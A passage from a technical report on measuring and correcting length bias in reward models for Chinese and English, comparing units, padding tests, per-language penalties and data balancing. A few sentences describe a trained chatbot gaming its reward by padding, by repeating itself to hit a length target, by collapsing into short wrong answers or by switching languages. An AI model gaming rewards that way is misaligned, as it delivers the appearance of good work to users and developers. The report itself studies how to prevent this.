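Here r is the correlation, and s_R and s_L are the standard deviations of reward and length. Two languages can have the same correlation but different slopes if rewards or lengths vary more in one language than in the other.

Suppose the correlation is 0.30 in both languages, and the standard deviation of length is a third of the reference answer's length in both. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 in English and 1 in Chinese, the slope is 1.8 points per reference answer in English and 0.9 in Chinese. The same amount of added content then goes with twice the gain in reward in English. Zhou and colleagues found unequal spreads, which suggests that this could easily happen in practice.

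Unlike the correlation within a language, the slope depends on the unit. Suppose a reward model adds exactly one point for each additional reference answer's worth of text in either language. The reference answer has 1,500 characters in English and 500 in Chinese, so the slope is 0.00067 points per English character and 0.002 per Chinese character. The table gives the slopes for the other units, multiplied by 1,000.

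| Unit | English slope (per 1,000 units) | Chinese slope (per 1,000 units) | How the Chinese bias looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3 times as strong |
| UTF-8 bytes | 0.67 | 0.67 | equal |
| Words | 3.70 | 3.03 | 18% weaker |
| Tokens at parity 1.02 | 2.67 | 2.61 | 2% weaker |
| Tokens at parity 1.7 | 2.67 | 1.57 | 41% weaker |
| Tokens at parity 3.21 | 2.67 | 0.83 | 69% weaker |

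The bias is the same in every row. A tester who knows the length ratio can undo the distortion:

relative strength = (Chinese slope ÷ English slope) × length ratio

In characters, this gives 3 × 0.33, or about 1. Any error in the length ratio causes an equal percentage error in the result, so a ratio that is 10% too high makes the Chinese bias look 10% too strong.

### Measures in which the unit cancels

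It's possible to avoid the length ratio by comparing two responses in the same language, A and B, and using only their relative length. Three measures do this:

log ratio = log₂(L_A ÷ L_B)

relative difference = (L_A − L_B) ÷ (L_A + L_B)

longer-wins share = pairs in which the longer response scores higher ÷ all pairs of unequal length

All three measures depend on the lengths only through their ratio, q = L_A ÷ L_B. The relative difference is (q − 1) ÷ (q + 1), and A is longer when q is above 1. If a change of unit multiplies every length in a language by k, the measures stay the same because (kL_A) ÷ (kL_B) = L_A ÷ L_B. For example, a Chinese pair of 600 and 400 characters has a log ratio of 0.58 and a relative difference of 0.2. The same two texts have the same values in English, or in any tokenizer, if the conversion is constant.

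The log ratio is the easiest to interpret. For each language, the tester fits

R_A − R_B = b × log₂(L_A ÷ L_B) + error

where b is the number of points gained when length doubles. The line has no intercept because it is arbitrary which response is called A. If a prompt has more than two responses, the tester can instead fit the slope to deviations from the prompt's averages, as in r_within, but with log lengths.

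The relative difference behaves almost the same way for small gaps but stays between −1 and 1, so pairs with extreme lengths have less influence. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between two anonymous chatbots, introduced this measure in 2024 to adjust its rankings for length. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot benchmark, divides each length difference by the standard deviation of those differences. This also cancels a constant conversion factor, provided the standard deviation is calculated separately for each language. Fein and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval learns its adjustment across all examples, so it may not hold for particular prompts. For the same reason, an adjustment learned mostly from English answers may not fit Chinese ones.

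The longer-wins share is robust because it ignores the size of rewards and the unit of length, but it depends on how much the lengths in a typical pair differ. Suppose that reward rises by 0.5 points per doubling of length, and that everything else affecting the difference in reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The longer response then wins 69% of the time if it is twice as long, but only 55% of the time if it is 20% longer. If a chatbot's Chinese answers vary less in length than its English ones, the Chinese share will be closer to 50% even if the bias is the same. Computing the share separately for narrow bands of the length ratio fixes this.

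All three measures fail when the conversion between units is not constant within a pair. This happens when only the prose doubles in the earlier explanation that contains 600 characters of code. In English, the prose grows from 900 characters to 1,800 and the whole answer from 1,500 to 2,400, or by 60%. In Chinese, the prose grows from 300 to 600 and the whole answer from 900 to 1,200, or by 33%. If both versions gain the same reward, the gain per doubling of total length is 63% higher in Chinese. A fixed overhead has a similar effect on short answers. Adding 7 template tokens to each of two answers, one of 20 tokens and one of 10, lowers their length ratio from 2 to 1.59.

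The measures also fail for a pair with one Chinese and one English response, because the two lengths then have different conversions.

Relative measures also make an assumption about the bias. Doubling a long answer adds more text than doubling a short one. If reward rises by one point for each reference answer's worth of content, doubling an answer with half that much content gains 0.5 points, and doubling one with that much gains 1. If a chatbot writes twice as much in English, the bias would therefore look twice as strong in English, even though the gain per unit of content is the same. It's worth reporting b together with the slope per reference answer, or comparing only answers with about the same amount of content.

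### The same reward models under three tests

A slope fitted to ordinary responses combines length bias with the reward that longer answers deserve, whatever unit length is counted in. Suppose the bias is 0.3 points per doubling of length in both languages, but longer answers are also better, by an amount worth 0.5 points per doubling in English and 0.2 in Chinese. The slopes are then 0.8 in English and 0.5 in Chinese. Quality could improve less with length in Chinese if the chatbot is weaker in Chinese and fills its longer answers with repetition.

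Results from Fein and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters. The table starts with their pooled Spearman correlations on RewardBench 2. The caption to one plot of these results gives length in characters. They also computed the Pearson correlation within each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, using 64 responses per prompt. The last column gives the change in accuracy on their school mathematics test when the correct answer is padded.

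| Reward model | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | Effect of padding on accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −11.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | −7.5 |

Judging by the pooled correlation, AllenAI-Llama-8B favors length more than the other two 8-billion-parameter models. But it scores padded answers so much lower that its accuracy falls from 81% to 56%. Both results can be right, because longer responses in RewardBench 2 may contain more useful content, or may answer prompts that get higher rewards in general, while the padding adds nothing useful.

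Differences between prompts seem to explain much of the gap between the first two columns. On the AlpacaEval responses alone, the average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.32 with prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

The padding test can help compare languages because a padded answer is longer in any unit, but the change in accuracy also depends on how easily the model tells correct answers from incorrect ones without padding. Suppose padding lowers the reward by one point in both languages. If correct answers in English have an average lead of 2 points over incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy falls from 98% to 84%. If the average lead in Chinese is only 1 point, with the same standard deviation, accuracy falls from 84% to 50%. The drop is more than twice as large in Chinese, although the penalty is the same. Testers should therefore also report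 the average change in reward.

### Regression on the difference in tokens

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, used a different measure while studying social bias and moral judgment in reward models. In one of their English tests, each pair consists of two short descriptions of situations, of which one is more pleasant. They fitted a logistic regression:

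ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in tokens)

P is the probability that the reward model prefers the more pleasant situation. β₁ measures the effect of length, and β₀ gives the result for two texts of equal length. The token counts came from each model's own tokenizer.

All five models preferred longer texts, with slopes from 0.068 to 0.136 per token. If the odds are otherwise even, a text with 10 more tokens wins 66% of the time at the lowest slope and 80% at the highest. Adjusting for length barely changed accuracy, because the more pleasant situations were not longer on average than the others.

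These slopes are hard to compare across models because a token is a different amount of text in different tokenizers. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter, since the regression uses only which text wins. Three of the models are based on Llama 3 or 3.1 and use the same tokenizer, so their slopes (0.068, 0.077 and 0.128) are in the same unit. The other two use different tokenizers, which probably matters little in English but would matter more in Chinese. Even within a single model, if the parity is 1.7, equal bias per unit of content would give a Chinese slope 41% below the English one, as in the linear case. Using the log ratio of the token counts instead of their difference would remove this problem.

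A logistic slope also shrinks when unmeasured features of the text have more influence on the choice. If awkward phrasing, for example, affects a model's preferences more in Chinese than in English, its Chinese slope will be lower even if length has the same effect on reward in both languages.

These slopes also can't be extrapolated to long answers. The texts averaged about 14 words, so one more token made a text roughly 6% longer, whereas it makes a 375-token answer less than 0.3% longer.

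Ghazaryan and Dönmez used matching as a second check on length. In another test, the models chose between a stereotypical sentence that fitted the context and an unrelated one. The unrelated sentences were shorter (6.6 words against 8.4), so the models might have preferred the stereotypical ones for their length. Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced each unrelated sentence with one from elsewhere in the dataset that had the same number of words and, as far as possible, the same number of characters. Every model's overall preference stayed in the same direction and became slightly stronger, so length didn't explain the preference.

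### The nearest evidence on Chinese and English

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, applied matching to several languages, including Chinese and English, to study whether safety training makes a chatbot less helpful in some languages than in others. For each of four chatbots, they compared responses from the released model and a copy whose tendency to refuse had been disabled. GPT-5-mini judged which response was more helpful. The "safety cost" is how often GPT-5-mini preferred the copy's response, with strong preferences counting for more.

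The judge might have been rewarding length, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs in which the copy's response had between 0.67 and 1.5 times as many tokens as the original's. This kept 66% of all pairs. The range is symmetric because 0.67 is about 1 ÷ 1.5. Both responses in a pair are in the same language, so a constant factor for converting tokens to another unit of length would cancel out of the ratio. In the table, a positive gap means that safety training reduced helpfulness more in Chinese than in English.

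| Chatbot | Median length ratio, English | Median length ratio, Chinese | Chinese-English gap, all pairs (points) | Gap, matched pairs (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.96 | −6.0 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.88 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.94 | +16.1 | +12.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.26 | 1.25 | −1.8 | −2.7 |

The copy of Gemma-3 wrote much shorter responses than the original in English, but only slightly shorter ones in Chinese. A judge that favors length would penalize the copy more in English, widening the gap between the languages. Matching reduced the gap by about a fifth, as expected if this preference contributed to it.

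Refusals could also explain the reduction. They tend to be short, so matching on length would remove many pairs in which the original model refused. Gemma-3 refused 37% of the Chinese prompts and 22% of the English ones on the hardest of the three benchmarks, so removing refusals would narrow the gap. Matching only the pairs in which both models answered would separate the two explanations.

Length can still matter within this band, since one response can be 50% longer than the other. The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested differed little from humans when the lengths were within 25% of each other, which suggests trying a narrower band. A narrower band leaves fewer pairs, so the tester should report how many remain in each language.

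This study tests a prompted judge, not a reward model, and it doesn't estimate how strongly length affects the judge in either language. The length results in *Cheems* cover only Chinese, while those of Mikhailov and colleagues concern judges and don't include Chinese. Zhou and colleagues scored the same responses in Chinese and English with reward models, but they related the rewards to total surprise instead of length.

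There is therefore no direct measurement of whether reward models have a stronger length bias in Chinese or in English. Guessing from the training data would be risky, because a model trained mostly on English preferences might apply the same bias to Chinese, or might have learned cues for wordiness that work only in English.

### Pairs that separate content from length

To measure length bias separately from the reward a response deserves for its content, the tester needs pairs of responses that differ in length but not in content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes how to make such pairs on a large scale, as well as pairs with the same length but different content.

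They started with a collection of 699,000 preference pairs, kept those in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the responses in two ways:

- To change length and keep content, it added or removed filler sentences, redundant phrases and repetition, or it paraphrased, summarized or reformatted the text.
- To change content and keep length, it removed details, replaced facts with others of the same kind, or turned figurative statements into literal ones and the reverse.

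This produced about 470,000 pairs of each type. A classifier then checked whether the content had stayed the same or changed as intended, and rejected about 1% of the pairs or less.

The rewritten responses can show whether a preference depends on length. Suppose a reward model prefers A, the longer response, to B. The tester replaces A with a version about as long as B, or B with a version about as long as A, keeping the content the same. If the model now prefers B, whether original or rewritten, the preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues called a pair length-biased if the preference flipped in more than half of such comparisons, and 47% of the pairs met this definition.

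That figure doesn't estimate how common length bias is in general, because the sample contained only pairs in which the preferred response was longer. A flip can also have other causes, since any rewording may reverse the order of A and B if their rewards are almost equal. It's also unclear whether the scoring model had been trained on preferences, and without that training its scores would mean little. The paper calls it a reference reward model but gives its name as OpenLLaMA-3B, which the paper elsewhere describes as an unaligned base model.

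They sorted responses into five bins by token count and treated those in the same bin as the same length, which would be a problem in a bilingual test. The "long" bin runs from 204 to 377 tokens, and the "very long" bin starts at 377. The reference answer is long in English, at 375 tokens, but very long in Chinese, where it takes 1.7 times as many tokens (638). The length ratio within each pair is a better criterion.

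### A test with translated pairs

Translating these pairs would make the method a direct comparison of Chinese and English. The procedure below, which is untested, adds a paraphrase to control for the effects of rewriting.

1. Collect a few hundred prompts with one response each, half written in Chinese and half in English.
2. Write three more versions of each response: a padded version with no new information, a worse version of the same length, and a paraphrase with the same content and length.
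3. Translate the prompt and all four versions into the other language. Have a bilingual reader check that the translator kept the padding and didn't repair the worse version.
4. Score everything with the reward model.
5. In each language, compute the length effect (padded minus original), the content effect (original minus worse) and the rewriting effect (paraphrase minus original).
6. For each response, subtract the English length effect from the Chinese one. Average the differences and bootstrap over prompts.

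The test needs no unit of length, because the padding has the same content in both languages. Each subtraction compares versions in the same language, so the language offset cancels if it is the same for every version. Differences in deserved reward mostly cancel too, because the padded version says nothing new. If the rewriting effect is close to zero, rewording alone can't account for the length effect.

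Here is an invented result:

| | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Padded version | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Worse version | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Length effect | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Content effect | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Length effect ÷ content effect | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Measured in reward points, the length bias is 50% stronger in Chinese than in English. It is weaker relative to the effect of content, which is more than 50% stronger in Chinese. The difference in points matters more if the training algorithm uses raw rewards, since padding then raises the reward of a Chinese answer more. The ratio of the length effect to the content effect matters more if the algorithm divides rewards by their spread among responses to the same prompt, or if a developer only uses the model to pick the best of several responses in one language.

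If the difference between the two length effects has a standard deviation of 1 point across responses, 300 responses give an interval of about ±0.11 points around the average. That would be narrow enough to detect the 0.2-point difference in the example.

The main practical risk is that translation changes the padding. A translator may shorten a redundant English phrase such as "currently in the present moment" without noticing. The tester can check for this by dividing the padded length by the original length in each language. If padding makes the English answers 40% longer and the Chinese ones only 30% longer, the translator has probably cut some of it, and the Chinese length effect will be too small. The best remedy is to restore the missing padding. Dividing each length effect by the log of its length ratio is a rougher remedy, because it assumes that reward rises by the same amount each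 time length doubles.

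## How to set a length penalty or correction that treats both languages alike

A length penalty can offset some of the extra reward that a longer answer gets from length bias. If the rate per character or token is the same for Chinese and English, the penalty for the same content is usually larger in one language than in the other. Developers can instead set a rate for each language, correct or balance each language separately, or compare lengths only among responses to the same prompt. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on a Chinese-English reward model, so the language comparisons below are based on arithmetic.

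### One rate for both languages

The usual penalty is

adjusted reward = reward − λ × length

where λ is a constant. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used 0.001 per character and credited the choice to earlier work. The credit is correct: Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, define length as the number of characters and list a penalty of 0.001.

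In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model ranked several responses to each prompt, and the chatbot then trained on the best and worst. With the penalty, the chatbot's answers on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, were 42% shorter on average. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favors long answers. Within prompts, their reward model's scores had an average correlation with length of only 0.06, so even a weak correlation may be worth correcting.

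The table applies this penalty to the reference answer, along with a token penalty of 0.004, which costs the English version the same.

| Unit and rate | English penalty | Chinese penalty | Over-penalized language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters, 0.001 | 1.50 | 0.50 | English, 3 times as much |
| Tokens at parity 1.02, 0.004 | 1.50 | 1.53 | Chinese, by 2% |
| Tokens at parity 1.7, 0.004 | 1.50 | 2.55 | Chinese, by 70% |
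| Tokens at parity 3.21, 0.004 | 1.50 | 4.82 | Chinese, over 3 times as much |

A penalty of 0.001 per UTF-8 byte would take about 1.5 points from both.

A rate that removes the bias in English can therefore leave a large bias in Chinese. Suppose the reward model adds 1 point for each reference answer's worth of text in either language. A penalty of 0.00067 per character cancels this in English but removes only a third of it in Chinese, so each additional reference answer's worth of Chinese still gains 0.67 points. The equivalent English-tuned penalty is 0.00267 per token. With that penalty, the same amount of Chinese would lose 0.70 points at a parity of 1.7 and 2.21 points at a parity of 3.21. The chatbot would learn to write too much in Chinese with the character penalty and too little with the token penalty.

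If the penalty rate is too high, a model can also score better by giving up on the task. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) discusses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a fixed amount per token, and warns that a large penalty may cause a model to collapse into short, incorrect outputs. At 0.001 per token, a correct reference answer in English scores 0.63, well above the −0.01 for a wrong answer of ten tokens. At a parity of 3.21, the correct Chinese answer scores −0.20, so the same penalty rewards the short wrong answer more than the correct one.

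Even in one language, a fixed penalty rate doesn't suit every reward model. Huang and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 per character worsened one model's ranking of chatbots and had no effect on another's, because the models' rewards are on different scales. Zhou and colleagues found that the spread of rewards can also differ between languages within one model. A rate that suits a model's English scores may therefore be too weak or too strong for its Chinese scores.

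A length penalty also applies regardless of why an answer is long. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reasons before proposing a search query, points out that a short output may reflect an obvious request or a lazy guess, and a long one may contain repetition or a necessary inference. Rewarding an exact target length doesn't solve this, because the model can reach the target by repeating itself.

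### A rate for each language

The simplest repair divides the English rate by the length ratio:

Chinese rate = English rate ÷ length ratio

A penalty of 0.001 points per English character becomes 0.003 per Chinese character. A penalty of 0.004 points per English token becomes about 0.0024 per Chinese token at a parity of 1.7, and about 0.0012 at 3.21. The reference answer then loses 1.5 points in both languages.

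Charging the same for equal content removes the same amount of bias from each language, which isn't enough if the bias is stronger in one of them. The padding test described earlier gives a rate that takes this into account:

rate = reward gained from padding ÷ length added by padding

Suppose padding makes the reference answer 40% longer, adding 600 characters in English or 200 in Chinese, and raises the reward by 0.4 points in English and 0.6 in Chinese. The measured rates are then 0.00067 points per English character and 0.003 per Chinese character. Dividing the English rate by the Chinese-to-English length ratio of 1/3 gives a converted Chinese rate of 0.002. With a penalty at that rate, the padding would still gain 0.2 points in Chinese. The measured rates make more sense for removing bias, and the converted rates for giving readers in both languages equally concise answers.

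It's also important to check the sign of the length bias, because several newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already score padded answers lower, and a length penalty would make that worse. The correction they tried on AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model that lost the most accuracy when they padded correct answers, raised its correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44. The correlation should rise if a correction weakens an existing bias against length. A reward model that scores longer answers higher in one language and lower in the other would need corrections in opposite directions.

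Mixed text is the main weakness of having one rate per language. Take the earlier programming explanation, with 900 characters of English prose or 300 of Chinese, plus 600 characters of code. At rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the English answer costs 1.5 points and the Chinese one costs 2.7, because the Chinese rate also applies to the code. Charging each script at its own rate fixes this:

penalty = 0.003 × Chinese characters + 0.001 × all other characters

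The penalty for the Chinese answer is now 0.9 + 0.6, or 1.5. This version also doesn't need a language label, so the penalty rate for a mixed answer can't change suddenly when its share of Chinese crosses a cutoff.

A badly set penalty can also encourage the chatbot to switch languages. At 0.001 per character, the penalty is one point smaller for an answer in Chinese than for the same answer in English. At 0.004 per token, with a parity of 3.21, English has the smaller penalty, by 3.3 points. Developers can discourage switching with a separate reward for using the prompt's language. The bonus in *Magistral* is 0.1, which might be too small to offset such a difference if the rewards were on the same scale. *LANG* (2026), a method for multilingual reasoning, gives no reward unless both the reasoning and the answer are in the language of the question.

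### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues proposed a correction that estimates the bias from the reward model's own scores, without retraining the model. It works as follows:

1. Score a large set of responses and record each one's reward and length in characters.
2. For a response of a given length, select a fixed fraction of the dataset with the most similar lengths.
3. Fit a straight line of reward against length to those neighbors, giving the closest ones the most weight.
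4. Reduce the weight of responses far from the line and fit again, several times.
5. Read off the reward that the line predicts at that length, and subtract it from the response's actual reward.

To compare two responses, the method subtracts the difference between their predicted rewards from the difference between their actual rewards. If a 2,000-character response scores 3.0 and a 1,000-character one scores 2.5, but the rewards predicted from their lengths are 2.8 and 1.9, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

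The method assumes that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths, that the data contain enough responses near each length, and that the bias changes gradually with length. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because it treats the entire average relation between reward and length as bias. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, object that length can be part of quality, for example when the prompt asks for a certain length. In a bilingual system, English users will usually specify that length in words and Chinese users in characters.

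Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, where the score is the average accuracy over four categories. Subtracting the fixed penalty of 0.001 per character and then applying the regression gave the largest average gain, 3.11 points. Four models got worse, by about a point at most. The average size of the correlation between reward and length was 0.29 originally, 0.21 after the fixed penalty alone, and 0.02 after the regression.

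The fixed penalty's contribution to the 3.11 points is puzzling. A local straight-line fit reproduces any linear trend exactly, so the regression should remove the penalty along with the bias and give the same result with or without the penalty. But the two versions differed a lot on AlpacaEval, where Huang and colleagues measured how much a chatbot's win rate varied when they told it to be concise or detailed. For one reward model, the variation was 9.0% with the regression alone and 25.6% with the penalty added. They attribute the penalty's poor performance to larger length differences in AlpacaEval, but different settings for the two versions seem a more likely cause.

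All of these tests used one regression for the whole dataset. In a Chinese-English dataset, the neighbors of a full 500-character Chinese answer include English answers of the same length with only a third of the content. The predicted reward then depends on which language is more common at that length, so it includes part of the language offset.

The table shows the damage in an invented example with the same language mix and lengths as the earlier pooling example. Chinese responses again score 1 point higher for the same content, but now the reward in both languages also rises by 1 point for each reference answer's worth of text. As a simple stand-in for the regression, the table uses the average reward at each exact length, assuming lengths are normally distributed.

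| Answer | Characters | Reward | Average reward at that length | Corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, half the content | 750 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| English, reference content | 1,500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese, reference content | 500 | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.1 |
| Chinese, double the content | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.2 |

The two reference answers end up with almost the same score, but the correction has made the length bias stronger in both languages. Doubling the Chinese answer raised its score by 1 point before the correction and by 2.1 points after it. In English, going from half the content to all of it raised the score by 0.5 points before and 1.5 after.

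This happens because most responses with 1,000 characters are English and have low rewards, so the correction subtracts little from a long Chinese answer's score. Most responses with 750 characters are Chinese and have high rewards, so a short English answer loses a lot. Removing the language offset from the example doesn't solve the problem, since doubling the Chinese answer's length would still raise its corrected score by 1.2 points. A real regression with a wide neighborhood would blur these effects.

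Fitting a separate regression for each language gives a corrected reward of zero for all four answers. Huang and colleagues report that a few hundred responses are enough and that correcting 300,000 takes 30 seconds on one processor, so running the method twice needs little data or compute. Mixed responses need their own group or a length that counts only prose, because the regression would otherwise compare a Chinese answer containing a lot of code with much longer prose answers.

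### Correcting a curved relation during training

Zhao and colleagues build the correction into the reward model's training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict the reward from the response's token count alone. The small network can learn a curve of any shape, and its training maximizes the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards. The reward model then continues training to rank the human preferences correctly and to bring the correlation between its rewards and those predictions close to zero. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps.

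On one of the two base models tested, the original reward model ranked 81% of pairs correctly when people preferred the longer response, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. After the correction, these figures were 74% and 66%, and overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. A fixed length penalty moved the original 81% and 57% only to 80% and 59%.

The fitted curve flattened at about 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's HH dataset of English conversations, and their plots cover lengths up to about 300 tokens, so the curve gives little evidence about answers as long as the reference answer. The curve may also flatten at a different token count in Chinese. If the reward depends on the amount of content, a curve that flattens at 100 tokens in English would flatten at 170 in Chinese, assuming a parity of 1.7. A curve fitted to English would then be too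 flat for Chinese answers between 100 and 170 tokens and would leave some of their bias uncorrected.

When a reward model is trained on both languages together, the pooled correlation between length and reward can be zero because a positive correlation in one language offsets a negative correlation in the other. Developers could fit a curve and compute the correlation for each language separately. Mixed text would again need separate treatment, since a single token count doesn't distinguish code from prose.

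### Balancing the training pairs

Another approach is to remove the preference for length from the data before training the reward model. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI did this for ChatGLM, a chatbot that works mainly in Chinese. The company had 221,866 comparisons, with an average of 268 tokens per response. It grouped the pairs into buckets by the absolute difference in token count between the two responses, then balanced each bucket so that the longer response was the better one in half the pairs.

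Within a balanced bucket, always choosing the longer response is right only half the time, so training doesn't reinforce that rule. Narrower buckets work better, according to Hou and colleagues, but they contain fewer pairs. The paper doesn't compare reward models trained with and without balancing, and it doesn't report the balance in each language.

A bucket can be balanced overall but unbalanced in both languages. In this invented example, the longer response wins exactly half of all pairs:

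| Language | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins | Longer-wins share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| Chinese | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Both | 500 | 500 | 50% |

A reward model can easily tell Chinese from English, so it could learn to prefer longer answers in English and shorter ones in Chinese. If it used only language and relative length, training with the standard loss would lead it to score the longer response 0.69 points higher in English and 1.10 points lower in Chinese.

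Bucketing by token difference makes such imbalances more likely. At a parity of 1.7, a difference of 170 tokens in Chinese represents as much content as 100 tokens in English, so the same bucket holds Chinese and English pairs with different gaps in content. *Cheems* found that people's preferences can depend on the size of that gap.

Balancing each language separately would fix the example. Discarding surplus pairs would leave 400 English pairs and 200 Chinese ones, a loss of 40% of the data. Weighting the pairs instead keeps all of them. In English, each pair in which the longer response wins gets a weight of 0.75, and each of the others gets 1.5. In Chinese, the weights are 2 and 0.67. The 100 Chinese pairs with a weight of 2 would then have a large influence, as would any mistakes in their labels. Grouping pairs by the ratio of their lengths instead of the difference would also make the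 buckets comparable across languages.

Balancing doesn't change what else the model learns from the labels. ChatGLM's annotators were told to treat an unexpected mixture of Chinese and English as a flaw. A reward model trained on their choices may score mixed answers lower for that reason, and a length correction shouldn't attribute those scores to length. Mixed pairs also need their own bucket or a length that counts only prose, because a difference in the amount of code would otherwise count as a difference in wordiness. If longer answers really are better in one language, balancing will hide that.

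After training with the balanced reward model, the chatbots mostly still wrote longer answers. Hou and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse responses, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper's percentages for the larger model don't match the token counts printed beside them, so the table in this report gives percentages recalculated from those counts.

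| Chatbot | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change, recalculated | Change, as printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGLM-32B with DPO | 305.6 | 410.9 | +34.5% | +32.6% |
| ChatGLM-32B with PPO | 305.6 | 379.6 | +24.2% | +22.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B with DPO | 255.3 | 427.5 | +67.5% | none |
| ChatGLM-6B with PPO | 255.3 | 237.4 | −7.0% | none |

The text says that every model's responses became longer, but the smaller model's became shorter with PPO. These changes don't show whether balancing worked, because there is no chatbot trained with an unbalanced reward model for comparison. Some of the added length could also be useful content.

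### Comparing an answer with similar answers

Another group of remedies replaces raw length with length relative to other responses. One option is to standardize within each language:

penalty = λ × (length − average length in that language) ÷ standard deviation in that language

Multiplying every Chinese length by the same number doesn't change the penalty, so the developer doesn't need a length ratio. But the formula treats each language's current average as normal, so an average English answer gets no penalty even if length bias has already made the chatbot wordier in English. The penalty also depends on how much lengths vary. If the amount of content varies half as much in Chinese answers as in English ones, adding the same content raises the penalty twice as much in Chinese. The averages depend on what users ask, too. If Chinese users mostly want short translations, an ordinary Chinese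 essay would look excessively long.

Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids the differences between users. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use a length reward of this kind. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for a correct response:

length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

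Four Chinese responses with 400, 500, 600 and 800 characters get length rewards of 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. English versions three times as long get the same rewards. Adding the same 600 characters of code to every response doesn't change the rewards either, because subtracting one length from another cancels the added characters. A wrong response gets the lower of its length reward and zero, so it gets no bonus for being short.

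*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticizes this design because it still pushes wrong responses to be shorter, which may make the reward easier to exploit. Arora and Zanette's method applies the length reward only to correct responses and measures length in standard deviations from the average for that prompt.

Both designs can exaggerate small differences in length. If all the responses to a prompt have between 500 and 510 characters, the shortest still gets 0.5 and the longest −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) studies this problem for rewards rather than lengths and concludes that dividing by the standard deviation is harmful when scores are noisy and close together. Removing that step improved both quality and diversity in its experiments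 with a reward model. If a chatbot's answers vary less in length in Chinese than in English, both designs will exaggerate small differences more in Chinese.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a formula that keeps the size of the difference. The target is the median length of the correct responses to the same prompt, and only longer responses pay:

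penalty = λ × (length − target) ÷ target

A response 20% longer than the target gets a penalty of 0.2λ in either language, and one 2% longer gets 0.02λ. But code that appears in every response lowers the penalty, especially in Chinese, because it lengthens the target and makes the same excess a smaller percentage of it.

The next table compares these remedies on the programming explanation with 600 characters of code. It shows the extra penalty for making the prose 50% longer and for adding 200 characters of code. The last two rows use λ = 1, standard deviations of 500 characters in English and 167 in Chinese, and the original explanation as the target.

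| Remedy | Longer prose, English | Longer prose, Chinese | More code, English | More code, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rate, 0.001 per character | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A rate for each language | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A rate for each script | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standardized within language | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Relative to a target for the prompt | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

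Only the rate for each script penalizes the two languages equally in both cases. The penalty relative to a target would too if it counted only prose, and it adapts to prompts that need long answers. A reasonable design for a Chinese-English chatbot would combine the two by using the script rates to convert each response to a common length, then comparing that length with the lengths of other responses to the same prompt.

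Within-prompt methods also assume that every response to a prompt is in the same language. If one response to a Chinese prompt is in English, a character count will make it look three times as long as an equivalent Chinese response. These methods can't detect padding that all the responses share either, so an answer twice as long as necessary gets no penalty if the others are just as long.

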